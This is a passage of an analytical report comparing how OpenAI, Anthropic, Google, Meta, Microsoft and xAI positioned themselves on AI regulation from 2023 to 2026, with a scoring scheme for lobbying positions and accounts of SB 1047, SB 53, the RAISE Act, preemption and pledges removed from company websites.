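It is unclear whether xAI filed a submission. Fortune, PYMNTS and Dinesh don't mention one, but none of them tried to cover all 10,068 responses. In July 2025, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that praised the finished plan, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The other three had asked for quite different things from one another, so xAI's praise is weak evidence of what it wanted.

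### Where the companies agreed and where they split

All six companies wanted faster permits for data centres and the energy to run them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon wanted federal agencies to adopt AI more quickly, and Meta wanted them to adopt open models in particular. OpenAI complained that the main security approval for cloud software took the government 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. Each company would profit from these changes, and none had a reason to oppose them.

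The companies disagreed much more about how to govern frontier models and who should have access to them.

| | Testing of frontier models | State AI laws | Chip exports | Open models | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary | Preempt those on frontier model security | Keep the tiers, move more countries to the top | Support both open and closed | Protect fair use |
| Anthropic | Required if there is evidence of critical national security risks | Silent | Tighten | Export limits on "certain model weights", without saying which | Silent, but its coalition defended fair use |
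| Google | Voluntary | Preempt those on frontier models | Ease the burden on cloud providers | Silent | Protect fair use and data mining |
| Meta | – | Objected to fragmentation | Exempt open models | No restrictions; use them in government | Executive order on fair use |
| Microsoft | Voluntary, industry-led standards | Objected to fragmentation | More countries in the top tier, stricter checks on data centres | – | Open up publicly funded data |
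| Amazon | Federal support for research on evaluations | Preempt | – | – | – |

The rows for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are based on accounts by Dinesh, PYMNTS, Platformer and Fortune, which cover only the main requests, so a dash there does not mean the company said nothing on the topic. Microsoft's entry on chips comes from a blog post by its president, not from its submission.

Objecting to a patchwork of state laws is a weaker position than asking Congress to override them, because a company that objects could want the states to coordinate instead. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) listed preemption and permissive copyright rules among the themes the submissions shared, but neither appears in Anthropic's submission.

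The companies agreed more about testing than the table may suggest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wanted the federal government to be able to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and Amazon wanted the government to pay for research on how to do these evaluations. They disagreed about whether developers should ever have to take part.

Google wanted less burdensome chip export controls but better-funded enforcement. OpenAI wanted fewer limits on friendly countries while keeping strict ones on China. Dinesh describes both companies, along with Meta, as opponents of stronger enforcement, but this confuses how many countries the controls should cover with how well the government should enforce them.

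### How the question shaped the answers

In its notice, the National Science Foundation asked for "the priority policy actions needed to sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". Anthropic opened its submission by supporting the effort "to define the priority policy actions needed to maintain and strengthen America's dominance". OpenAI put a line from Trump's executive order at the top of its letter but omitted a word, changing "global AI dominance" to "global dominance". Google quoted the same line. AI Progress repeated the notice's phrase "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". A count of the word "dominance" in these filings would therefore mostly measure how closely the companies followed the government's wording.

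The companies also chose other words that suited the administration. OpenAI and Google both quoted Vice President J.D. Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit, in which he had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer wrote that the companies had heeded his warning, and counted the word "safety" once each in the OpenAI and Google submissions and not at all in Meta's. OpenAI's submission actually uses the word three times, but one use is in the name of the AI Safety Institute and the other two concern international standards and foreign regulators. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) likewise found that some of the most common themes matched the administration's pro-industry stance.

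The notice explains the companies' tone better than it explains their requests. It left room for proposals on risk and regulation, and some companies made requests that the new administration was unlikely to welcome. Anthropic wanted to keep an institute from the Biden years and to build on Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Google recommended preserving existing restrictions and risk-management rules for the use of AI in national security. OpenAI could have asked for a narrow federal testing requirement, as Anthropic did, and presented it as a way to beat China. Instead, it proposed an arrangement that was "purely voluntary and optional," which the notice did not require.

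### Altman returns to the Senate

OpenAI's filing did not mention licensing, which shows only that the company had stopped asking for it. Altman went further in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Lima-Strong reported that, when asked about approval before release, Altman said making developers vet their systems first would be "disastrous". That conflicts with his 2023 written testimony and his bolder answer to Senator Kennedy.

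Altman's 2025 testimony is the closest match for his 2023 appearance because senators asked him about the same policy instrument both times. But several senators in 2023 were already interested in licensing, whereas Cruz had called the 2025 hearing to discuss how to win the AI race. Altman's answer suited his audience each time. Both answers are therefore good evidence of what OpenAI's chief executive was willing to ask for in public, though they are poor evidence of his private opinion.

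Altman had told Senator Hirono that the licences were meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House that innovation was about to multiply human ingenuity "as we approach AGI". By the company's own description, the period for which Altman had wanted licences was beginning, but OpenAI was now asking for a voluntary partnership. Altman's defenders could consistently say that he had only ever wanted licences above a high threshold and that requiring them of every developer would be disastrous, but this would not explain the change.

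## Telling a change of wording from a change of policy

On the day OpenAI filed its submission, Fortune (2025) wrote that Altman had "begged for AI regulation many times" but that the company now wanted the Trump administration to protect it from state AI bills. Both statements are accurate, but Altman asked for federal licensing in 2023, while OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in 2025. A company could want both at once, since a federal licensing law could override the states' rules. To find out whether OpenAI reversed itself, an analyst has to compare its requests on each policy instrument separately, without mixing in the arguments that accompanied them.

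### Models from political science and climate policy

Definitions of framing often do not clearly separate wording from policy. In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. If the remedy is part of the frame, it is hard to say that a company changed its frame but kept its position.

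*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, takes an approach that suits the labs better. The study covers 98 issues in Washington and sorts lobbyists into "sides" by the outcome each wanted from the government, whether or not they worked together. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis* (2009), Heike Klüver hand-coded interest groups' answers to a European Commission consultation on carbon dioxide emissions from cars and compared the results with those of text-analysis software. The groups were all reacting to the same plan, so their positions are fairly easy to place on a scale. The AI Action Plan RFI contained no plan to react to, so a company's silence in 2025 is harder to interpret.

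Climate policy has a working model for scoring companies. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying, asks the same questions of each public source, such as consultation responses, advertising and statements by senior managers. One question, for example, is where the company stands on a carbon tax. Scorers rate each of the 96 pairings of source and question on a five-point scale. An algorithm then weights the pairings, allows for those that are irrelevant to a company and computes an overall score.

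InfluenceMap's marks run from −2 to +2. Its scoring guide gives +1 for a statement supporting renewable energy legislation and +2 for an action such as writing to a policymaker in support of emissions standards. InfluenceMap leaves out a company's own emissions and energy use unless they bear directly on policy, which in effect separates position from conduct. *LobbyMap Methodology* says the system should produce identical results whoever does the scoring.

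Some of InfluenceMap's method does not carry over to AI. Its *Comments and Questions* explains that scorers compare each piece of evidence with benchmarks from outside authorities. The scoring guide, for instance, refers to the timescales of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. Frontier AI has no authority of comparable standing, so an AI scale can record whether a company supports a policy instrument but not whether it is right to. InfluenceMap also counts evidence for up to five years and gives the newest the most weight. That suits a ranking of companies today, but it would understate a change between 2023 and 2025, because the 2023 testimony would still count towards the 2025 score.

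### A procedure for the labs

The following steps adapt the climate model to measure change in one company.

1. Choose texts of the same type from each year, and compare written texts with written texts and spoken answers with spoken answers.
2. Find every passage that bears on each of seven instruments: licensing, mandatory testing, independent audit, a federal AI body, preemption, liability and export controls. Search by meaning, since the company may not use the usual name.
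3. Score each instrument on the scale below, and write down the reason along with any condition or threshold.
4. Record separately the frame in which the company argues for its requests.
5. Have a second person repeat the work without seeing the first set of scores, and publish the disagreements.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +2 | Asks for the instrument in law or another binding form |
| +1 | Supports it with a hedge or a condition, or in a weaker form |
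| 0 | Discusses it without taking a side |
| −1 | Wants to narrow it, or to put something weaker in its place |
| −2 | Rejects it, or asks the government to rule it out |
| S | Silent |

Voluntary schemes need a separate rule because a coder could read an offer of voluntary testing either as weak support for testing or as a way to avoid a requirement. Here, a voluntary scheme scores +1 if the company leaves room for a later requirement and −1 if its proposal specifies that the scheme must stay voluntary.

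The scores measure how much a company supports each policy instrument, not how strict it wants the government to be. A company can score +2 for asking the government to remove rules, as with preemption, or to add them, as with licensing, so adding up the rows would be meaningless.

The table covers Altman's May 2023 testimony, Amodei's July 2023 testimony, and the two companies' March 2025 submissions, all scored with the scheme. For OpenAI, it also includes scores for what Altman told senators in person in both years. Anthropic's scores come only from written texts.

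| | OpenAI 2023 | OpenAI 2025 | Anthropic 2023 | Anthropic 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Written +1: government "should consider" licensing or registration. Spoken +2: would create a licensing agency | Written S. Spoken −2: vetting before release would be "disastrous" | S: no licence by that name | S |
| Mandatory testing | Written +1: tests before release, through the licensing or registration to be considered. Spoken +2: models must pass specific tests | Written −1: "purely voluntary and optional". Spoken −2: same answer as above | +2: models "should have to pass" tests before release | +1: required if there is evidence of critical national security risks |
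| Independent audit | Written +1: external testing. Spoken +2: would require independent audits | Written S | +1: an "auditing regime", but the mandate he described was for tests | +1: more third-party testing, with no duty to accept it |
| Federal AI body | Written S. Spoken +2: an agency that can revoke licences | Written +1: a "front door" in the Commerce Department, without power to compel | +2: NIST to oversee tests that models must pass | +1: keep the AI Safety Institute and hire testers |
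| Preemption | S | Written +2: override state rules on frontier model security | S | S |
| Liability | Written S. Spoken +1: "clear responsibility" for companies, no specific rule | Written −1: protection for companies that join the partnership | S | S |
| Export controls | S | Written +1: strict for China, looser for most other countries | +1: keep chips and equipment from "bad actors", no specific rule | +2: control the H20 and tighten other rules |
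| Frame | Risks of increasingly powerful models; also US leadership | Freedom, and competition with China | National security first; also loss of control, bias and privacy | National security and prosperity |
| Safety duties on a developer if the government granted everything | Licence or registration, and tests, above a threshold | None, and fewer under state law | Pass tests and meet security standards | None until the evidence is in; state law unchanged |

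### OpenAI's reversal rests on few cells

OpenAI's written scores changed on all seven instruments. On four of them, the company went from silence to a view, which can't show that it changed its mind. On licensing and audits, it went from support to silence. Its written position went from support to opposition only on mandatory testing, where its score moved from +1 to −1.

The spoken scores show a much larger change, from +2 to −2 on both licensing and testing, but both −2s come from a single answer about approval before release, so they count as one piece of evidence. Altman's spoken answers in 2023 were also bolder than his writing. In May he told Senator Kennedy that he would form a new agency. When Kennedy asked in writing what Congress should consider in drafting AI legislation, Altman's reply of 22 June (*Questions for the Record*, 2023) began by pointing out that a wide range of existing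 laws already applied to AI. The gap between these answers, given five weeks apart, comes from the difference between speech and writing, and it gives a rough idea of the scale's margin of error. A one-point change between years could easily come from the occasion, but a swing from +2 to −2 in the same setting is too large to explain that way.

OpenAI's frame changed as well. In 2023 Altman presented government intervention as a way to reduce AI's risks. Two years later, according to Fortune (2025), he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow America's AI efforts. Lehane (2025), the vice president who signed OpenAI's submission, wrote that people's freedom to benefit from advanced AI needed protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". He also argued that state laws help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against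 Chinese ones. That argument links the new frame to the request for preemption, so the reading that OpenAI changed both its frame and its position holds.

### Anthropic's frame narrowed and its main request weakened

The corresponding reading of Anthropic is that it changed its framing more than its position. This comparison is loose because the two changes have no common unit, but each can be examined in the texts.

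Anthropic's framing changed less than a reader of the 2025 submission might assume, because national security was already Amodei's main argument in 2023. He divided AI's risks that year into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones such as help with biological attacks, and long-term ones that at the extreme could threaten humanity as a whole. He most wanted senators to focus on the medium-term risks. He thought the long-term risks were too "abstract and distant" for policy, and that it might be best to approach them indirectly, by working on nearer problems that would "serve as practice".

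By 2025 the other two groups had almost disappeared. About all that remained of the long-term concern was Anthropic's (2025) proposal to study security requirements to ensure "sufficient control" over highly autonomous models. Amodei had treated that concern indirectly because it seemed distant, but that reason had become weaker. The company now expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields to arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

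Anthropic's position softened on testing and on the powers of a federal body, and hardened on export controls. The drop on testing matters most because the 2023 proposal centred on it, but its size depends on how the coder reads the word "could". Amodei wrote that models "should have to pass" safety tests, which earns +2, but where he mentioned legislation he wrote that it "could" mandate them. A strict coder might give him +1 and find no change in the score. The written reasons would still show that in 2025 Anthropic added a condition and removed the requirement to pass. On balance, the familiar reading overstates Anthropic's consistency, because its frame narrowed to an argument it had already put first and its most important request became weaker.

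The choice of instruments affects both results. None of the seven rows covers disclosure, although in March 2025 Anthropic said it was "essential" for the administration to find ways to encourage companies to share more about how they develop and test models. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic's response to the finished plan, describes transparency standards as a crucial next step. A row for copyright would count against OpenAI. In the record of the 2023 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, Altman says that creators "deserve control over how their creations are used", but in 2025 OpenAI wanted the government to protect training on copyrighted work as fair use.

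### Hard cases

A conditional demand scores +1 no matter how hard the condition is to meet. Anthropic did not say which officials would judge the evidence for a testing requirement, or by when. A coder should record those gaps and whether the company's own findings already come close to meeting the condition, as Anthropic's results on biological weapons arguably did.

A threshold limits which models a rule covers without delaying the rule itself, so it belongs in the notes on scope and does not lower the score. If Congress had enacted Altman's licence in 2023, the rule and the regulator would have been in place when the first model crossed the threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 proposal, officials would still have to make the case for a rule at that point.

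When a company drops a request without opposing it, its score goes from a number to S, so the coder can't calculate a change. The coder can only write "dropped" and look for another text that shows whether the company's position changed. Altman's testimony eight weeks after the submission settled the question for licensing. The submission leaves it open for audits, and a keyword search would be misleading. Lehane mentions audit reports and third-party penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system, but only as evidence that software is secure enough for federal agencies to buy. Neither involves auditing a model for dangerous capabilities.

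A new request can also cancel an old one without contradicting it. Preemption is compatible with strict regulation if Congress replaces state rules with a federal standard. OpenAI proposed no such standard. Insurance Journal (2025) summarised OpenAI's proposal as relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models. Scoring each instrument separately misses the combined effect of such requests, so the table's last row lists the duties that would remain if the government granted every request. Anthropic's 2025 requests would also have created no immediate federal duty to test, but would have left the states free to impose one.

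When an institution is renamed, some of its work may change while the rest continues. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as an end to using national security as a pretext for regulation. The renamed centre stayed within NIST and kept much of the old work, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The Commerce Department also told it to look for back doors in foreign AI systems, act as industry's main point of contact in the government and resist burdensome foreign regulation.

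Anthropic had asked the administration in March to "preserve" the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI had suggested "reimagining" it. Each got part of what it wanted. The renamed centre's new tasks closely resemble OpenAI's proposals for a single front door and for checks on foreign models, though this does not prove that OpenAI's submission caused them. A coder should score the powers and tasks that a company wants a body to have, and ignore its name. Neither the institute nor the centre could force a developer to hand over a model, so a request to keep either one scores +1. Anyone who counted mentions of the "AI Safety Institute" would find a drop after June 2025 because the government had renamed it.

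### The objection that frames are substance

Some critics would reject any separation of frame from position, because the way a company describes a problem influences which risks officials look for. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) how much description alone can affect people's choices. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease outbreak. When the options described lives saved, 72% chose the certain result over the gamble, but only 22% did when the same options described deaths.

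A reader objected to Anthropic's 2025 submission in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. The reader had hoped the company would say that AI could go wrong by accident, without an "evil person" misusing it, and that the remedy might be to change what developers build instead of testing it afterwards. The reader compared this to fitting seatbelts in cars. Amodei made a similar point in 2023 when he compared AI models to cars and airplanes, which can be lethal "if designed badly or misused". The 2025 submission discussed misuse but not bad design.

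This objection is right about testing. Amodei's tests could have measured whether a system was able to escape control, while the 2025 proposal covered national security risks, so an agency that followed the later text might never run the escape test. Coders can record this under the scheme as a softening of the position, and should, because a test that covers fewer dangers is narrower in scope. But if they also treated every change of argument as a change of policy, they would mark a company down for adapting its language to a new administration while asking for the same thing.

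The objection still partly holds where the request stays the same or becomes stronger. Amodei's "breathing room" argument for chip controls in 2023 also gave officials a reason to regulate American labs. In 2025 Anthropic asked for tighter controls to "widen the U.S. AI lead", a goal that gives them no such reason. A score of +2 for export controls cannot show this difference.

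## Positions on specific bills in 2024 and 2025

Senator Blumenthal had no draft law when he questioned the AI companies in 2023, but California had one by 2024. A company responding to a pending bill has to accept or reject someone else's choice of threshold, enforcer and penalties, and legislators may change the text in response. A company's letter about a bill is therefore better evidence of its position than a general call for regulation, provided the analyst notes which version of the bill the company had read.

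### What SB 1047 required

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, with tests for "critical harms" such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required a yearly outside audit from 2026. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued.

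Altman had asked Congress for much of what SB 1047 required in 2023, including tests before release and independent audits. The bill was less strict than the licensing he had proposed, because no agency had to approve a model and developers designed their own tests. It also largely exempted existing models, as he had wanted. Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told legislators in early 2024 that models large enough to be covered did "not yet publicly exist", according to an analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The main difference was that Altman had asked for a federal law rather than a state one.

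### Two letters of 21 August 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about the amended bill on the same day, which makes their letters an unusually close match.

In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, mainly over who should regulate. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that biological and nuclear risks were national security matters that belonged with federal agencies, which had the expertise. He argued that states would weaken the defence against those risks if they competed for the same few specialists. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, but did not say which of its requirements would do so. He did not object to audits, tests or incident reports in themselves.

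In the letter, Kwon said that OpenAI supported federal regulation, but he did not mention licences or compulsory tests. The letter is still compatible with Altman's earlier request for a federal licence.

Anthropic had already written to the legislature on 23 July. In that letter Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill "in its current form" and promised its support only if legislators made all its amendments. Among other things, it wanted them to:

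- drop a proposed new state agency, the Frontier Model Division
- stop the state from suing over the contents of a safety protocol before any harm had occurred, while letting it act against missing or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophes
- make a developer share liability for a catastrophe if flaws in its protocol had contributed
- allow 15 days for reporting an incident instead of 72 hours
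- protect only employees as whistleblowers, and not contractors

Legislators adopted many of the amendments and rejected many others. In the August letter, which Amodei signed, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this". Amodei still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and worried that the state's rules for auditors could distract them from safety. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, so listing Anthropic as a plain supporter of SB 1047 overstates what he wrote.

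The July letter also helps date Anthropic's softening on tests. A year after Amodei called for mandatory tests, the company wrote that developers should have to publish a protocol, but that the state "should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". It argued that the science was too young and that officials might be wrong about what works. Anthropic had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product. Amodei told Newsom that prescriptive rules could make more sense later, perhaps in as little as two to three years.

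Anthropic asked for liability measures in 2024, but took no position on liability in its 2023 testimony or its 2025 filing.

### Meta, Google, Microsoft and Musk

Meta had written in June about an earlier, stricter version of the bill. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, objected that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the tests in the bill and that it placed "unrealistic obligations" on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. These objections are compatible with Meta's White House pledge on red-teaming, because the pledge set no passing standard, while the bill would have let the state challenge the quality of Meta's tests.

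Google registered as opposed to the bill unless it was amended. It warned that state oversight could fragment regulation and urged California to align with federal efforts, according to *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google as saying the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. But ThePrint attributes a very similar warning to Meta, so the phrase is weak evidence about either company.

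Google had opposed a federal AI regulator in 2023, and Meta had not been among the companies calling for licences, so neither changed its position by resisting SB 1047. Microsoft is harder to classify because its president had praised a licensing framework in 2023. In August 2024 the company had taken no position on SB 1047 and said it would prefer federal legislation, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*.

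The main evidence of xAI's position is a post by Musk on 26 August, in which he wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California should "probably pass" the bill, as Fortune (2024) reported. Two weeks later, xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, signed a statement of support from employees of leading AI firms, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Musk's post is better evidence than Keele's signature, but neither is a letter from the company.

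Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). All these letters and statements came before the November 2024 election, while the president was Biden, a Democrat who had called on Congress to regulate AI. But the companies knew federal policy might change, because the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's executive order.

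### Trade associations in 2024

The associations often took a harder line than their members. Two days after the OpenAI and Anthropic letters, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. The Chamber preferred a national approach and, in arguing against the bill, pointed out that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments. Those commitments were meant to last only until binding rules applied.

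Another coalition of associations had argued earlier in the year that SB 1047 would confuse developers because Biden's executive order already imposed similar requirements. The coalition wrote that the order required developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security to notify the government when training them and to share safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for this argument.

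The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, repeated its concerns for open-source developers while Newsom was considering a veto. Its statement closely matches Meta's letter. When a member has published nothing itself, an analyst should code the association's position separately, because members can disagree with their association or with one another.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, requires much less. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers above the same computing threshold must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and publish basic information about each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The bill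 does not require models to pass a test, and amendments of 5 September 2025 removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three days after those amendments. The bill contained much of what the company had wanted in July 2024, including a public framework whose contents the state does not dictate, 15 days for incident reports and no whistleblower protection for contractors. In its letter to legislators, Anthropic contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also wrote that the new duties would formalise what it and other labs already did, so the bill would require little new of the company. But the law would make it harder for any large lab to abandon those practices under competitive pressure, which was Anthropic's main argument for it.

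OpenAI was not on the committee's list of supporters or opponents. In a letter to Newsom quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the company urged California to "harmonize" with federal and global frameworks and warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". SB 53 partly met this request by letting state officials accept compliance with a federal standard that was at least as strict. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it.

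TechNet, an association that represents Google, opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). They complained that the bill's revenue threshold left out small developers with powerful models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. Many opponents of SB 1047 had warned that it would hurt start-ups, although the three associations wrote that their own view had not changed. They also asked for 60 days to correct a violation before paying a fine.

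New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, was closer to what AI companies had requested in 2023. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, and required safety tests, detailed protocols and incident reports, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. A company could not release a model if its own tests found an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

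Altman and Amodei had both wanted the government to keep models off the market if they failed safety tests, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic campaigned for RAISE. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, criticised it. The Future of Life Institute lists Google and Meta as opponents based on letters and statements from groups such as CCIA and Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, told Transformer that some of the groups he consulted had engaged seriously with his drafts, and that venture capital groups were among the most vocal opponents. The industry's lobbying against RAISE therefore can't all be attributed to the labs.

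### The moratorium and the call for federal rules

The ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation was part of Trump's budget bill until the Senate removed it in July 2025. It would not have replaced developers' state duties with federal ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lobbied against it, and Amodei argued in The New York Times in June that states should keep the power to set safety and transparency standards. The institute also lists OpenAI, Google and Meta as supporters of preemption, but mostly on the basis of their March filings to the White House, which supported preemption in general and were made before the House drafted the moratorium. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta also pressed for preemption.

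| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Preemption (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Urged California to follow federal and global frameworks | No position found | Supported |
| Anthropic | Support if amended; later, benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Supported | Policy chief critical | Opposed the moratorium |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Association only: opposed unless amended | Associations only: opposed | Supported |
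| Meta | Critical letter | Favourable remark after passage | Associations only: opposed | Supported |
| Microsoft | No position; preferred federal law | – | – | Objected to fragmented state rules |
| xAI | Musk: "probably pass" | No position found | No position found | No position found |

Companies accused of inconsistency usually reply that they wanted federal rules, not state ones. Their worry about differing state laws has some basis. A company covered by both the New York and California bills would have had 72 hours to report an incident in New York and usually 15 days in California, under different thresholds and very different fines. Bores said the best version of his own bill would be a federal one.

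OpenAI's conduct on federal proposals only partly supports this reply. In its SB 1047 letter, OpenAI backed Biden's executive order, which imposed binding reporting duties on some developers. It also named three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. OpenAI said these would, respectively, give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widen access to research resources, and fund AI education. None of those aims requires a developer to test a model. After Trump revoked the order, OpenAI did not ask for equivalent duties in its March 2025 filing.

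In 2025, OpenAI and Google both proposed only voluntary testing at the federal level. A preference for federal rules can explain why they opposed a state bill, but not why they didn't ask for a comparable federal one. A company might reasonably have thought such a request hopeless, but it could still have made its support for preemption conditional on a federal standard.

Anthropic also preferred federal regulation but was willing to support state legislation. Amodei told Newsom in August 2024 that national security risks might in theory be best handled at the federal level, but that he feared Congress would not act in time. The company gave the same reason for endorsing California's SB 53.

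### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

The institute's index of AI companies' safety practices includes an indicator for policy engagement, which groups evidence on each company under the EU's AI Act, American state bills and preemption. The indicator has no grades for individual entries and no rule for weighing them, so its implicit criterion is whether a company supported or resisted safety legislation. The index does not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

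The institute supported SB 1047 and SB 53, and it published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which Altman rejected. Its choice of bills therefore reflects its own priorities, and a company that sincerely thought SB 1047 was badly designed would look worse in the indicator than in a neutral record.

Some entries also need checking against the original letters. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because of duties such as third-party evaluations and incident reporting, but Kwon's letter does not object to either. In its later edition, the institute lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on SB 53, although it quotes the company's letter to Newsom on the next line. It also treats Anthropic's stated preference for federal rules in 2025 as a departure from an earlier focus on the states, but Amodei had said much the same in August 2024. These errors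 do not all favour one company. Analysts can use the indicator to find leads, but should not use it as a score.

### Positions in 2026

By April 2026 attempts to preempt state laws had repeatedly failed, and the White House's latest proposal to Congress would be hard to pass, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*. Anthropic was still backing state transparency bills while calling for a federal standard. OpenAI had published proposals on tax reform and a four-day working week, and Lehane said it was promoting them in the states, where they had a better chance. This emphasis was new for OpenAI, which had spent two years warning about state rules. But the proposals concerned the economy, and Kwon had accepted in 2024 that states could legislate on AI outside frontier safety.

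## Pledges removed from company websites

A company can delete a promise about its own conduct from its website without telling anyone, and outsiders will notice only if they saved a copy. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all removed text containing such promises between January 2024 and March 2025. Google appears to have withdrawn its promise, whereas Anthropic said its policy had not changed and restored the text within six months.

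### Anthropic's list of commitments

Anthropic launched a web page about its voluntary commitments in November 2024. The page covered 72 promises from the previous 16 months, according to Swift (2024) in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*.

By early March 2025 Anthropic had renamed the page "Transparency Hub" and the commitments it made to the White House in 2023 were missing. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies, pointed this out on X, and outlets including People of Color in Tech covered it, in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The missing commitments included promises to research bias and to share information across the industry about managing AI risks. Separate commitments to the Biden White House on sexual images made with AI stayed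 on the page, so Anthropic had not removed everything it promised Biden, although pledges against sexual abuse were also less contentious in 2025 than pledges about discrimination.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the edit "isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. He added, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments." People of Color in Tech paraphrased him as saying that the removal was unintentional, but the remarks it quoted do not include that claim or an explanation of how the text disappeared.

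The White House commitments later reappeared on Anthropic's hub, where they were fourth on a list of eight in the version updated on 28 August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The version updated on 23 July 2026 still has a list of voluntary commitments, and a label under each topic names the related ones. None of these labels mentions the 2023 White House commitments, but the August 2025 labels didn't mention them either, even though they were on the list then. The labels therefore can't show whether Anthropic has removed them from the list again.

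Anthropic also softened a statement on the hub that is unrelated to the list. In an earlier copy, Anthropic (2024) stated that by default it did not train its models on users' prompts, including those of free users. By July 2026, the company instead stated on the hub that customers could opt out of training, which means users now have to act to get a protection that used to be automatic.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

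Google made its pledge in 2018, after an outcry over its work on Project Maven for the US Defense Department. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, recounts that Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems. The promise appeared in the company's AI principles, in a section on applications it would not pursue.

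Google's AI principles used to include a section listing four categories of applications it pledged not to pursue: weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international law. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, reported that all four were still on the company's page on 30 January 2025. On 4 February, Google published new principles without that section.

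Google's pledge was narrower than many headlines suggested. According to Data Center Dynamics, it excluded weapons and anything else whose main purpose or use was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", so it probably allowed software for military logistics. It ruled out surveillance only when that surveillance violated internationally accepted norms. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) overstates the old policy as a refusal to build any tool that could be used for weapons or surveillance.

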